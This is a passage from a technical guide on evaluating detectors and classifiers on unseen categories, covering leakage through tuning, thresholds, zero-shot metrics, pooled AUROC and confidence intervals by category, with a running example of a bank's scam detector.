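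The largest exception is the study by Teterwak and colleagues, where CLIPood beat plain training by 12.6 points over all the images. CLIPood keeps the fine-tuned model close to its pretrained state, so its advantage may come from preserving what CLIP learned in pretraining. How much of the network is trained matters in other cases too. The method in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) beat plain training by 2.1 to 4.2 points on three datasets when only the layers above a frozen network were trained. In the one comparison that fine-tuned the whole network, on photographs, both scored about 95%.

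Researchers still disagree about the third selection rule. *Moment Alignment* (2025) defends it as more realistic, because few people would deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the place where it will be used. The argument fits a bank that has already collected 50 fake job offers. But that bank should claim only that its detector works on job offers after tuning on 50 examples, because the category is no longer unseen. The bank can't use the rule for next year's scams, because it has no examples of them to tune on.

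The benefit of tuning on the test domain is often small. Yu and colleagues measured it at 0.07 to 1.26 points on two large datasets. When they had to choose one setting for three test domains, the benefit shrank by 35% to 79%, since a setting that suits one domain by chance is less likely to suit all three. They also describe a less visible leak, in which a researcher follows the first rule but has already used test results to decide which range of settings to search.

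### Nested selection

The second rule in DomainBed is a form of nested selection, in which the tester holds out another category for tuning. Suppose the bank is testing on prize draws. The engineers proceed as follows:

1. Put the prize draws away, both fake and honest.
2. For each candidate setting, train on two of the three remaining kinds of message and score the detector on the third. Repeat this so that each of the three has a turn.
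3. Choose the setting with the best average score.
4. Retrain on all three kinds with that setting.
5. Test once on the prize draws.

Researchers then repeat the procedure with each of the other categories as the test category. With k categories and m candidate settings, this takes k × ((k − 1) × m + 1) training runs. For four kinds of scam and 20 settings, the total is 244, which takes little compute for a probe but a lot for a large language model. Using a single tuning category for each test category reduces the total to 84.

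Nested selection imitates the real problem, but it does not always find better settings. In DomainBed, plain training scored 3.2 points lower with nested selection than with the first rule. Most of that gap came from the coloured digits, and on the other six datasets the difference was 0.8 points. With only three or four training domains, an average over the left-out domains is a noisy guide to the best settings. Both rules keep the test category out of tuning, so the bank can use either, as long as it chooses before seeing any test scores.

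### Shared templates and near-duplicates

Examples from different categories can still be almost the same. The usual version of Rotated MNIST, one of the DomainBed datasets, uses the same 1,000 handwritten digits in every domain, rotated to a different angle in each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regarded this as a leak of test data and gave each domain its own digits.

In text, the usual cause is a shared template. Suppose the bank's engineers wrote some of their scams themselves, including "Your parcel is waiting. Pay the fee here" and "Your prize is waiting. Pay the fee here". Each message contains six sequences of three consecutive words. The messages share four sequences and have eight distinct ones between them, so the overlap is 4/8, or 50%. If the engineers first replace "parcel" and "prize" with the same placeholder, the overlap rises to 100%, which reveals the template.

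As a check, the engineers can mask names, numbers and topic words, compute this overlap between every test message and every training message, and read the closest pairs. Searching by embedding similarity can find paraphrases that share few words. The engineers should then remove the matching messages from the training set, or keep all messages from one template on the same side of the split.

They should first find out where the template came from. If real criminals reuse the sentence "Pay the fee here" in every kind of scam, it is a legitimate cue that will probably appear in the next kind too. If the sentence recurs only because one engineer wrote all the examples, it will not recur in real scams.

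### Thresholds, prompts and repeated tests

The threshold is also a setting. Suppose a threshold of 0.8 gives an acceptable false-positive rate on the training categories, and the detector catches 40% of fake job offers. An engineer who looks at the scores of the job offers might lower the threshold to 0.5 and report that the detector catches 75%. The bank could not have known to do this before the job offers arrived. AUROC cannot reveal the change, because it does not depend on which threshold is chosen.

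A cut-off used to analyse results can leak in the same way. Teterwak and colleagues separated well-matched from poorly matched images at a score of 0.21 because test accuracy began to climb there. They call the choice somewhat subjective and released all the scores so others can try different cut-offs. The split is still useful for description, but the size of the difference between the two groups depends partly on a cut-off chosen after seeing the results.

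When the detector is a language model that follows written instructions, information about a held-out category can leak through the prompt. If an engineer reads the job offers that the detector missed and adds "watch for requests to pay a registration fee" to the prompt, the leak happens without a single new training example. The prompt should be final before its author reads any test messages. This conflicts with the earlier advice to define every category and check the definition against examples, so one person should write the definitions and another should write the prompt.

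Even a tester who follows all these rules can get misleading scores by reusing the same test set many times. If a detector's true accuracy is 70%, its measured accuracy on 200 test messages has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/200), or 3.2 points. If the engineers test 20 equally good versions and keep the one that scores highest, its score will be about 6 points too high on average, assuming the versions make independent errors. Real versions tend to fail on the same messages, which makes the inflation smaller.

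*Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls benchmarks for unseen domains contradictory because researchers look at the same test domain many times. Limiting the number of looks, as DomainBed does, reduces the problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also mention a technique that adds random noise to each reported accuracy, so a researcher learns less about the test set from each look.

The most reliable remedy is a second held-out set that nobody has used. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) is a good example. It uses the PACS dataset to develop a rule for choosing among saved versions of a network, fixes the rule's main components, and then applies the rule to 360 training runs on two other datasets. It did not fix one part of the rule in advance, so it labels the comparisons that depend on that part as exploratory.

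### A checklist

Before training:

- Search the pretraining data for the held-out category, if they are public. Check synonyms and broader terms as well as the exact name.
- Score the pretrained model on the held-out category before any training, and keep the result for the report.
- Include at least one category that is newer than the pretraining data.
- Mask names, numbers and topic words, then look for near-duplicates between the training and test sets.

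During tuning:

- Write down the selection rule and the range of settings before seeing any test scores.
- Choose the settings, the threshold and the prompt using only the training categories.
- Keep the test messages away from whoever writes the prompt.

When reporting:

- Write "unseen in labelled training" unless the pretraining data are known to exclude the category.
- State how many times anyone has scored a model on the held-out set, including versions that were later abandoned.
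- If a test result led to a change in the detector, treat that category as a tuning category from then on and test the new version on a different one.

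## Scoring seen and unseen categories

Suppose the bank's detector is tested on 1,000 messages and is right on 95% of the 900 parcel notices and 55% of the 100 prize draws. Its overall accuracy is 91%, which hides the near-failure on prize draws. The average of the two category accuracies is 75%. The 91% would better predict accuracy on future messages if they arrived in the same nine-to-one proportion, but the proportions in a test set usually reflect which messages were easy to collect.

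Xian and colleagues therefore averaged accuracy over categories when they compared zero-shot methods, as A(S) and A(U) do. One published accuracy of 84.7% on AWA1, the animal dataset, fell to 82.0% when they recalculated it this way. The difference grows as the number of photographs per category becomes more uneven. AWA2, their replacement for that dataset, has 1,645 photographs of horses and 100 of moles. A classifier that recognised every horse and no moles would score 94% on these two categories if accuracy were averaged over photographs, and 50% if it were averaged over categories.

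When some classes are tiny, per-class averaging includes scores that mean very little on their own. The 500 rarest classes in ImageNet have about one photograph each, so a classifier's accuracy on any one of them is usually 0% or 100%. The average over all 500 can still be useful.

### Choosing among seen and unseen labels together

Early tests of zero-shot learning made the task easier than it would be in practice. They used only photographs of unseen animals and let the classifier choose only among those animals' names, so a classifier trained on horses could not mistake a zebra for a horse. In generalised zero-shot learning, the test photographs include both seen and unseen animals, and the classifier chooses among all the names.

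Chao, Changpinyo and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study and Analysis of Generalized Zero-Shot Learning for Object Recognition*, measured how accuracy changes when a model must choose among both seen and unseen categories. One method's accuracy on unseen animals fell from 73.4% to 0.4% when it could also choose the names of seen animals, while its accuracy on seen animals stayed at 81.0%. It labelled nearly every unseen animal as a seen one. This happened because the part of the classifier that scores "horse" had learned to give low scores to the other training animals, but had never had a zebra as a negative example.

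A score for this setting has to penalise a method that does well on only one of the two groups. Xian and colleagues used the harmonic mean. If S is the accuracy on seen classes and U the accuracy on unseen ones, both with all the names available, then

H = 2·S·U / (S + U)

On the AWA1 dataset, ALE scored 76.1% on seen categories (S) and 16.8% on unseen categories (U). The harmonic mean (H) is 2 × 76.1 × 16.8 / 92.9 = 27.5%, while the arithmetic mean is 46.5%. The table compares ALE with three other methods on the corrected split, which has no test classes in the pretraining data. All four methods date from before 2018, so these results don't show how current models perform.

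| Method | Unseen animals, only unseen names available | S | U | Arithmetic mean | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | 59.9% | 76.1% | 16.8% | 46.5% | 27.5% |
| SYNC | 54.0% | 87.3% | 8.9% | 48.1% | 16.2% |
| ConSE | 45.6% | 88.6% | 0.4% | 44.5% | 0.8% |
| GFZSL | 68.3% | 80.3% | 1.8% | 41.1% | 3.5% |

ConSE is only two points behind ALE by arithmetic mean, although it recognised almost no unseen animals. SYNC is ahead of ALE by arithmetic mean but well behind it by harmonic mean (H). H is at most twice the lower of the two accuracies, so a high S cannot make up for a U near zero. GFZSL was the best of the four under the old, easier test but did very poorly under the new one.

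Researchers still use H, but they sometimes calculate it from an easier test. *OpenworldAUC* (Hua, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises a common way of testing image-and-text models such as CLIP, in which the model chooses only among seen names for images of seen classes, and only among unseen names for images of unseen classes. This H ignores any confusion between seen and unseen classes. For ALE it would be at least 67%, because U would be 59.9% and S would be at least 76.1%.

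Hua and colleagues propose a measure that includes confusion between seen and unseen classes. It is the probability that, given one random example from a seen class and one from an unseen class, the model classifies the first correctly among the seen classes, classifies the second correctly among the unseen classes, and gives the first a higher score for belonging to the seen group. If these three events were independent, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, the measure would be about 0.50.

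### Calibrated stacking and the seen–unseen curve

A low U can mean that a method cannot recognise unseen classes, or only that its scores for seen classes are too high. Chao and colleagues separated the two with calibrated stacking, which subtracts a constant γ from the score of every seen class before the classifier picks the highest:

prediction = the class c with the largest value of f_c(x) − γ·[c is a seen class]

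Here f_c(x) is the score of class c for photograph x, and the bracket is 1 for a seen class and 0 for an unseen one. Suppose a photograph of a zebra scores 0.80 for "horse", a seen class, and 0.65 for "zebra", an unseen one. With γ = 0, the classifier predicts "horse". With γ = 0.2, the score for "horse" drops to 0.60 and the classifier predicts "zebra". The classifier predicts only unseen classes if γ is very large and only seen classes if γ is very negative.

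Each value of γ gives a pair of accuracies, S and U. Plotting all the pairs produces the seen–unseen curve, and the area under it summarises how well a method can do on both groups at once. The area is 1 for a perfect classifier.

Changpinyo and colleagues later compared H before and after calibration in *Classifier and Exemplar Synthesis for Zero-Shot Learning* (2018). On AWA1, calibration raised H from 0.8% to 46.4% for ConSE and from 27.5% to 59.4% for ALE. Most of ConSE's failure had come from the bias towards seen names, which a single constant could correct. ConSE was still the weaker method, with an area of 0.350 against 0.504 for ALE.

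Like any other setting, the constant γ has to be chosen without using the test data. Le Cacheux, Le Borgne and Crucianu (2018), in *From Classical to Generalized Zero-Shot Learning*, used a form of nested selection. They treated some training classes as unseen and picked the γ that gave the highest H on those classes together with photographs set aside from the other training classes. They chose the strength of regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple) in the same way. Averaged over eight methods, the two changes together raised H from 28.5% to 42.2% on a dataset of birds and from 28.2% to 57.1% on AWA2.

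The curve is more informative than H for comparing uncalibrated methods, because H then depends heavily on how biased each method is. It is also more informative when the future mix of seen and unseen classes is unknown. A method with S = 60% and U = 60% has the same H as one with S = 90% and U = 45%. If a tenth of the photographs come from unseen classes, the first method classifies 60% of all photographs correctly and the second 85.5%. If nine tenths do, the first still classifies 60% correctly, but the second only 49.5%. The curve gives the accuracies at every setting of γ, so a user can choose the setting for the mix they expect.

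Le Cacheux and colleagues object that the area does not show how well the classifier will perform in practice, where it has to run with one value of γ. This objection is fair and applies to any area under a curve. Changpinyo and colleagues recommend reporting calibrated H together with the area, because the two can rank methods differently. On AWA1, one of their methods had a larger area than its predecessor (0.481 against 0.454) but a slightly lower calibrated H (58.9% against 59.6%).

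### Pooled and per-category AUROC

A scam detector has only two labels, and seen and unseen scams share one of them, so the detector does not choose between seen and unseen category names. A different problem arises when a tester pools the scores from all the categories to calculate a single AUROC.

Suppose category A has 90 scams and 10 honest messages, and category B has 10 scams and 90 honest messages. The detector has learned only to recognise the category. It gives every message in A a score of 0.9 and every message in B a score of 0.1. Within either category it can't tell a scam from an honest message, so its AUROC there is 0.5. The pooled AUROC compares each of the 100 scams with each of the 100 honest messages, which makes 10,000 pairs:

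| Scam from | Honest message from | Pairs | Result | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 90 × 10 = 900 | Tie | 450 |
| B | B | 10 × 90 = 900 | Tie | 450 |
| A | B | 90 × 90 = 8,100 | Scam scores higher | 8,100 |
| B | A | 10 × 10 = 100 | Scam scores lower | 0 |
| Total | | 10,000 | | 9,000 |

A tie counts as half, so the pooled AUROC is 9,000/10,000 = 0.90. In general,

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within categories) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across categories)

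where w is the share of pairs in which both messages come from the same category. Here w is 0.18. It shrinks as categories are added: with 20 categories of equal size and balance, it is only 0.05, so 95% of the pooled score comes from comparing messages of different kinds.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same numbers in real data. The paper studies programs that watch an AI agent at work and predict whether the agent will fail. One agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, failing once on the first and nine times on the second. A predictor that scores every attempt with its task's failure rate, without looking at the attempt, has an AUROC of 0.90 when the tasks are pooled and 0.5 within each task.

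Across about 80,000 attempts at 3,591 tasks, a predictor that does not watch the agent reached an AUROC of 0.945. Published systems that do watch the agent report 0.85 to 0.94. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained their own predictor on the agent's first five turns. Its AUROC was 0.69 when they pooled all attempts and 0.54 when they compared only attempts by the same agent at the same task. The pooled figure could help someone decide which tasks to give the agent, but it is poor evidence that the predictor can be used to decide when to stop an attempt.

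A tester can calculate how much of a pooled score the category alone could explain. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) proves that scoring every example by the share of positives in its group gives the highest AUROC possible from group membership alone. For categories A and B this maximum is 0.90, so a pooled score of 0.91 would be weak evidence that a model detects anything beyond the category. If every category contains a single label, the maximum is 1. In Fomin's benchmark of malicious prompts, 11 of the 17 datasets had only one label, so AUROC compared their prompts only with prompts from other datasets.

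Pooling can also make a detector look worse than it is within each category. *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics* (2025) notes that inconsistent scores between groups can lower the overall AUROC even when the ranking inside every group is good. Suppose scams score 0.9 and honest messages 0.6 in one category, while scams score 0.5 and honest messages 0.2 in another. The AUROC is 1.0 within each category, but pooling equal numbers of all four kinds of message lowers it to 0.75, because the scams in the second category score below the honest messages in the first. Leave-one-category-out testing is prone to this error because a different model scores each category, and the models may use different parts of the scale.

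The lower, pooled AUROC is still useful if one detector produced all the scores. A bank that runs one detector with one threshold for all its messages needs scores that are comparable across categories, and in this example no single threshold separates scams from honest messages in both. The pooled AUROC is therefore worth reporting after the AUROC of each category.

The tester can summarize the per-category values by averaging them. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses a plain average and warns that pooling can reverse the ranking of two methods. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) uses a weighted average over groups of patients and leaves out any group with fewer than 30 positive–negative pairs. A group with five patients who responded to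 treatment and six who did not has exactly 30 pairs, so it would be included. The researchers set this minimum before the analysis, so they could not drop a group because its score was inconvenient.

### When the ranking holds up and the threshold fails

AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so it can stay high even when the detector fails at the threshold the bank has chosen. Suppose that on familiar categories three scams score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and three honest messages score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. On fake job offers, an unseen category, the scams score 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, and honest messages from recruiters score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The AUROC is still 1.0, but at a threshold of 0.5 the detector misses every scam and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%.

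Detectors of AI-generated images often fail in this way. One detector tested on the Expert part of *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for studying such detectors, had an AUROC of 0.81. But it scored almost all images, real and generated, below the default threshold of 0.5, so it caught only 12% of the generated ones. The detector with the highest AUROC, 0.92, ranked fifth by F1 at the default threshold.

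Yang, Goenawan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* that detectors learn the visible flaws of the image generators in their training data. A new generator leaves different flaws, so the scores of its images shift towards "real" by roughly the same amount, while the scores of real photographs stay the same. The remedy, similar to calibrated stacking, is to subtract one constant from every score, which is equivalent to moving the threshold.

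The theory behind this uses the logit, the logarithm of the odds that an image is fake, which is zero when the probability is 0.5. If real images have not changed, the best rule for the new data is to report a fake when logit + Δ is above zero, where

Δ = ln( p_new(x | fake) / p_train(x | fake) ) + ln( q_new(1 − q_train) / (q_train(1 − q_new)) )

The first term measures how much more common an image like x is among the new fakes than among the old ones. In the second term, q is the share of images that are fake. If the fakes themselves do not change but their share falls from 50% to 10%, the second term is ln(1/9), or about −2.2. The best threshold then rises from a probability of 0.5 to 0.9, assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad.

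A single constant corrects the threshold only if the first term is about the same for all the new fakes. Taken literally, this assumption requires the new fakes to be a subset of the kinds already in training, which is not what people usually mean by a new generator. The assumption works better as a rough description of cases where the scores of the new fakes all shift by about the same amount. The method also needs some images from the new source, labeled or unlabeled, to estimate the constant, so that source no longer counts as unseen.

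Researchers have to report how they chose the decision threshold. *ArtifactBench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated music, uses separate calibration data to choose the threshold at which a detector catches the most generated tracks while flagging at most 5% of human ones, then keeps it fixed. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) instead chooses the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives) on validation data, and fixes it before testing on unseen generators.

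By contrast, *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) uses the test data to pick the threshold that best separates real from generated images. In the job-offer example, this would put the threshold between 0.30 and 0.35 and give 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for a frozen threshold. The 100% is only an upper limit on the accuracy a better threshold could achieve.

The same threshold can produce different false-positive rates in different categories. A threshold that flags 5% of legitimate parcel notices might flag 1% or 30% of legitimate messages from recruiters, so the tester needs to measure the rate again on each held-out category.

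### Categories with only one label

If a held-out category contains only scams, accuracy is the share of scams that the detector catches, also called recall. If it contains only honest messages, accuracy is one minus the false-positive rate. A detector can get a perfect score on either kind of category by giving the same answer every time. If a benchmark has three categories of scams and one of honest messages, a detector that flags everything has an average accuracy of 75% across the four categories.

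The tester should therefore report recall and the false-positive rate in separate columns. A category with only positives or only negatives has no AUROC, because it has no positive-negative pairs to compare. If it has only positives, the tester can borrow negatives, as *REALIS* does when it compares the images from each generator with the same set of real images. This makes the results comparable across generators, but any peculiarity of those real images affects every result. Borrowed negatives also bring back the problem of positives and negatives that differ in topic, so the report should name their source.

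Some researchers use the area under the precision-recall curve. Guessing gives an area equal to the share of positives, 0.5 in a balanced category and 0.1 in one with 10% scams, so areas are comparable only between categories with the same share of positives. A small drop in area can also accompany a large drop in recall at a fixed precision. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) reports areas of 0.979, 0.921 and 0.919 for three held-out families of image generators. With the threshold set so that 95% of flagged images were AI-generated, the detector caught 91%, 73% and 74% of the AI-generated images.

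### What to report

A reader can check a claim about unseen categories if the report gives:

- the score for every category, with its numbers of positives and negatives
- the worst category by name, next to the average
- seen and unseen scores side by side, from the same measure and, where possible, for the same categories
- the threshold, the data used to set it, and whether it was final before the test
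- recall and the false-positive rate at that threshold for each held-out category
- for a classifier that names classes, S and U as well as H, and which names were available to it.

The bank's main table might look like this, with invented numbers. Each category has 200 scams and 200 honest messages, and the engineers set the threshold for each row using the other three categories.

| Category | AUROC, category in training | AUROC, category held out | Scams caught, held out | Honest messages flagged, held out |
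|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel notices | 0.99 | 0.95 | 84% | 4% |
| Prize draws | 0.99 | 0.93 | 78% | 3% |
| Security alerts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 45% | 1% |
| Pleas from a supposed relative | 0.99 | 0.72 | 40% | 12% |
| Average | 0.99 | 0.89 | 62% | 5% |

The detector catches fewer than half the scams in each of the last two categories, but for different reasons. It ranks security alerts well, but the threshold is too high for them. A lower threshold would catch many more of those scams, with some additional false alarms. The detector ranks pleas from relatives poorly, so lowering the threshold for them would flag many more honest messages. The bank would do better to collect examples of these pleas or look for a cue that the detector lacks.

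## How many held-out categories a claim needs

The bank's last table gives an average AUROC of 0.89 on held-out categories. It covers 1,600 messages but only four kinds of scam, and leaving out one kind, the pleas from relatives, would raise the average to 0.94. The sample size for a claim about new categories is the number of categories, so another thousand messages of the same four kinds would hardly make the average a better guide to a fifth.

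### Variation between and within categories

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. The same approach works for categories. Suppose the tester draws K categories at random from all those the detector might meet, tests one fixed detector on n examples from each, and averages the K accuracies. The variance of that average is

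σ_b²/K + σ_w²/(Kn)

Here σ_b is the standard deviation of the detector's true accuracy across categories, and σ_w² is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong result within a category. Collecting more examples per category shrinks only the second term.

Suppose the bank tests its detector on eight new kinds of scam, with 500 messages of each. The mean accuracy is 80%, and the standard deviation between categories is 15 points. If the engineers treat all 4,000 messages as independent, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/4,000), or 0.63 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±1.2 points.

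Accounting for the variation between categories gives a much wider interval of ±12.6 points, or 67% to 93%. The total variance of a single result is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, of which 0.15² = 0.0225 is between categories and 0.1375 is within them. The variance of the mean is therefore 0.0225/8 + 0.1375/4,000 = 0.00285, and the standard error is 5.3 points. The engineers multiply the standard error by 2.36 (from Student's t distribution) instead of the usual 1.96 because they have only eight categories from which to estimate the spread.

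With 20 messages per category instead of 500, the interval would be ±14.3 points, so the other 3,840 messages narrow it very little. If the bank spread the same 4,000 messages over 40 categories, the interval would be ±4.9 points.

Survey statisticians express this loss of information as a design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of the variance that lies between categories, here 0.0225/0.16 = 0.14. The design effect is about 71, so the 4,000 messages are worth about 56 independent ones. In *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026), repeated runs of the same task had similar costs, with an intraclass correlation of 0.37 to 0.55, so the 712 runs of each method were worth only 38 to 45 independent tasks. The effect varies a lot between tests. Miller found that allowing for groups of related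 questions made the standard error 3.05 times as large on one reading-comprehension test and only 1.10 times as large on another.

The narrow interval, ±1.1 points, is still the right one if the bank wants to know only how the detector will handle new messages of these eight kinds, because the categories are then fixed and the first term of the variance disappears. NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in its *New Report* (2026) between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

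Readers can calculate an interval by category if a paper reports a score for each category. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on visual puzzles from 16 concept areas, with ten puzzles in each. The model solved 95 of the 160, or 59%. The paper's interval, 52% to 67%, treats the puzzles as independent. But the model solved nine out of ten puzzles in some areas and two out of ten in others. The standard deviation between the 16 area scores is 21.7 points, so an interval based on areas runs from 48% to 71%.

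Part of that spread is chance, because ten puzzles give only a rough estimate of accuracy in an area. Subtracting the variance expected from chance leaves a standard deviation of about 16 points, close to the 15 assumed for the bank. (The training data included puzzles from the same collection, so this example illustrates the arithmetic and is not a test on unseen categories.)

### Intervals from a small number of categories

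Many testers use a bootstrap instead of a formula. It works for any score, including AUROC:

1. Draw K categories at random from the K tested, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each one, draw n examples with replacement.
3. Calculate the average score.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, resamples task families first, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It also weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), the 228 tasks in version 1.1 of METR's data come from 79 families.

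The resulting intervals can be very wide. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take people about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

With few categories, even a bootstrap by category gives an interval that is too narrow. For the bank's eight categories, it would give about ±10 points instead of ±12.6, because it treats the spread among those eight as known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked several methods on simulated tests for which they knew the true accuracy. When data were scarce, both ordinary intervals and intervals adjusted for groups missed the true value too often. Only a Bayesian model that estimated the overall accuracy and the spread between groups together was reliable at every sample size. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual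 minimum for standard errors adjusted for groups. With 11 to 20 groups, it puts the false-alarm rate of a nominal 5% significance test at 8% to 12%.

Whether a bootstrap resamples tasks or whole categories can change a conclusion. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) compared a small data-analysis agent with a larger model on 80 tasks from ten template families. The agent was 23.7 points ahead. The bootstrap interval excluded zero when tasks were resampled, but ran from −12.5 to +56.2 points when families were. The paper keeps its original verdict because its plan, fixed before the test, was to resample tasks. It also notes that ten families are too few for a reliable bootstrap. These are good reasons not to switch analyses after seeing the results, but the 23.7-point lead is still weak evidence that the agent would be ahead on an eleventh family.

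A comparison between two methods often needs fewer categories than a claim about one method, because a category that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference on each question first and averaging afterwards. The results for LOKI, the system that searches for scam websites, show how much this can help with categories. LOKI's average toxicity over five held-out categories was 0.22, with an interval of ±0.08. Its lead over DistilBERT varied only between 0.01 and 0.04, and averaged 0.026 ± 0.014. The five categories are fairly good evidence that LOKI beats DistilBERT, and poor evidence of how many scams it would find in a sixth. (Both intervals use rounded scores and treat the five folds as independent, which is only an approximation.)

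### A bound that does not depend on the spread

The interval of ±12.6 points assumes that accuracies follow a roughly bell-shaped curve across categories, and eight categories are too few to confirm that. Suppose a detector is right on 95% of messages in most categories but on only 10% in one category out of twenty. A sample of eight categories would include no bad category two times out of three, and the interval would then be narrow and miss the true average.

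Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption. It requires only that the tester draws the categories independently and that the detector is fixed beforehand. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average is then within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2K) )

of the true average over the whole population of categories. For 20 categories and 95% confidence, this is √(ln 40/40) = 0.30, or about ±30 points. The number of examples per category does not appear in the formula. The table compares the bound with the t interval for the bank's case, a standard deviation of 15 points and 500 messages per category.

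| Held-out categories | t interval | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±24.0 points | ±67.9 points |
| 8 | ±12.6 points | ±48.0 points |
| 20 | ±7.1 points | ±30.4 points |
| 50 | ±4.3 points | ±19.2 points |
| 100 | ±3.0 points | ±13.6 points |

The bound is loose because it allows for the worst possible spread, in which the detector is always right on some categories and always wrong on the rest. Narrowing the bound to ±10 points takes 185 categories. It can still be useful with fewer when the score is high. For example, an average of 95% over 20 categories establishes that the true average is at least 64%, which is well above chance.

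The bank may care less about the average than about the next kind of scam. If that kind is another independent draw, it is as likely as any of the K tested kinds to have the lowest score of the K + 1. That probability is 1/(K + 1), which is 11% for eight tested kinds and 5% for 19.

The engineers can also count failures. Suppose they define a failure as accuracy below 70%, and none of the K held-out categories fails. They can then be 95% confident that the share of all categories that would fail is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/K). This bound is 31% for eight categories and 14% for 20. To get the bound below 5%, they need 59 categories without a failure.

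### Why leave-one-out scores are not independent

These calculations are for one fixed detector, but leave-one-category-out trains a different detector for each category. With 20 categories, any two detectors share 18 of their 19 training categories. Each category is in the training data of the other 19 detectors, so a category with many wrong labels can lower every score in the table.

If every pair of scores has correlation r, and each score has variance σ², the variance of their average is

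(σ²/K) × (1 + (K − 1)r)

This is the design effect again, with categories in place of examples. For K = 20 and r = 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large as for independent scores, so the interval should be 1.7 times as wide. The tester can't estimate r from a single round of leave-one-out, because an influence that moves all 20 scores together does not change the spread between them. An interval calculated from the folds is therefore only a rough guide, and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

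Resampling the categories before the split can put the same category in both the training and the test set, because a category may be drawn twice. Running leave-one-out first and then resampling the resulting scores avoids this.

With a bank of many categories, researchers can avoid the problem by testing one detector on a fixed block of held-out categories, though this leaves fewer to train on. K is still the number of categories in the block, so it is 4 for T0, the language model tested on 11 datasets from four held-out tasks.

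### One pool of task families, divided 120 times

*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example of how much the choice of unit matters. It studied agents that complete tasks by calling software tools. At each step, the agent can ask the user a question, look something up, make a change it can undo, or make one it can't. Liu and colleagues saved a simulated environment at 1,036 of these decision points, tried every permitted action from each, and let the agent finish the task, which produced 3,115 outcomes. They scored each outcome by whether the task succeeded, minus penalties for interaction and for unauthorised irreversible actions.

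Liu and colleagues then trained a controller, a small model that chooses the agent's next action. The decision points came from 82 task families. The researchers split the families at random into training and test sets 120 times, with no family in both sets. For each split, they trained a new controller and tested it on about 16 families. The table gives the controller's average lead over three alternatives, with two 95% intervals for each. The first interval comes from the variation between the 120 splits, and the second from resampling the families.

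| Alternative | Average lead | Interval from partitions | Interval from families | Ratio of widths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single action, always repeated | 0.0092 | 0.0061 to 0.0123 | −0.0005 to 0.0374 | 6.0 |
| Best prompted language model | 0.0107 | 0.0064 to 0.0150 | −0.0210 to 0.0436 | 7.5 |
| Rule based on the model's stated confidence | 0.0068 | 0.0023 to 0.0113 | −0.0393 to 0.0262 | 7.3 |

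By the first method, the controller clearly beats all three. By the second, every interval includes zero.

The 120 test sets contain about 1,900 family results, but these come from only 82 families, each tested about 23 times. Another 360 partitions would halve the standard error without adding any families. The variation between partitions measures how much the result depends on how the tester divides this pool, not how much it would change with a different pool. Even the wider intervals are probably too narrow, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because they had used the same pool throughout development.

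Liu and colleagues then ran the 120 controllers, unchanged, on 89 new families. The average lead over the best single action rounded to 0.0000. A perfect controller would have led by 0.0377 on these families, compared with 0.1107 on the original pool. If the controllers had achieved the same share of the possible lead as on the original pool, 8.3%, they would have led by 0.0031. Liu and colleagues put the measured result ten standard errors below that. This overstates the certainty, because the standard error comes from 120 controllers tested on the same 89 families.

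On the new families, the controllers could no longer tell which action was best. Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC for each of the four actions, and none was above chance on these families, according to both the paper's text and a figure caption. On the familiar families, two actions were above chance according to the text, asking the user (0.64) and making a reversible change (0.57), but the caption gives the number as three.

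Some results still held after resampling by family. In complete tasks, the controller with a rule for handing control back to the agent beat adapted versions of two published methods by 0.15 and 0.14, and both family intervals excluded zero. Its gain over the agent alone on the new families was smaller, at 0.02 to 0.06 depending on the size of the agent's language model. Two of the model sizes had family intervals, and both intervals included zero.

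The weighting also changed whether three other rules for limiting the controller's interventions helped. They improved the score when Liu and colleagues averaged over partitions but lowered it when every family counted equally.

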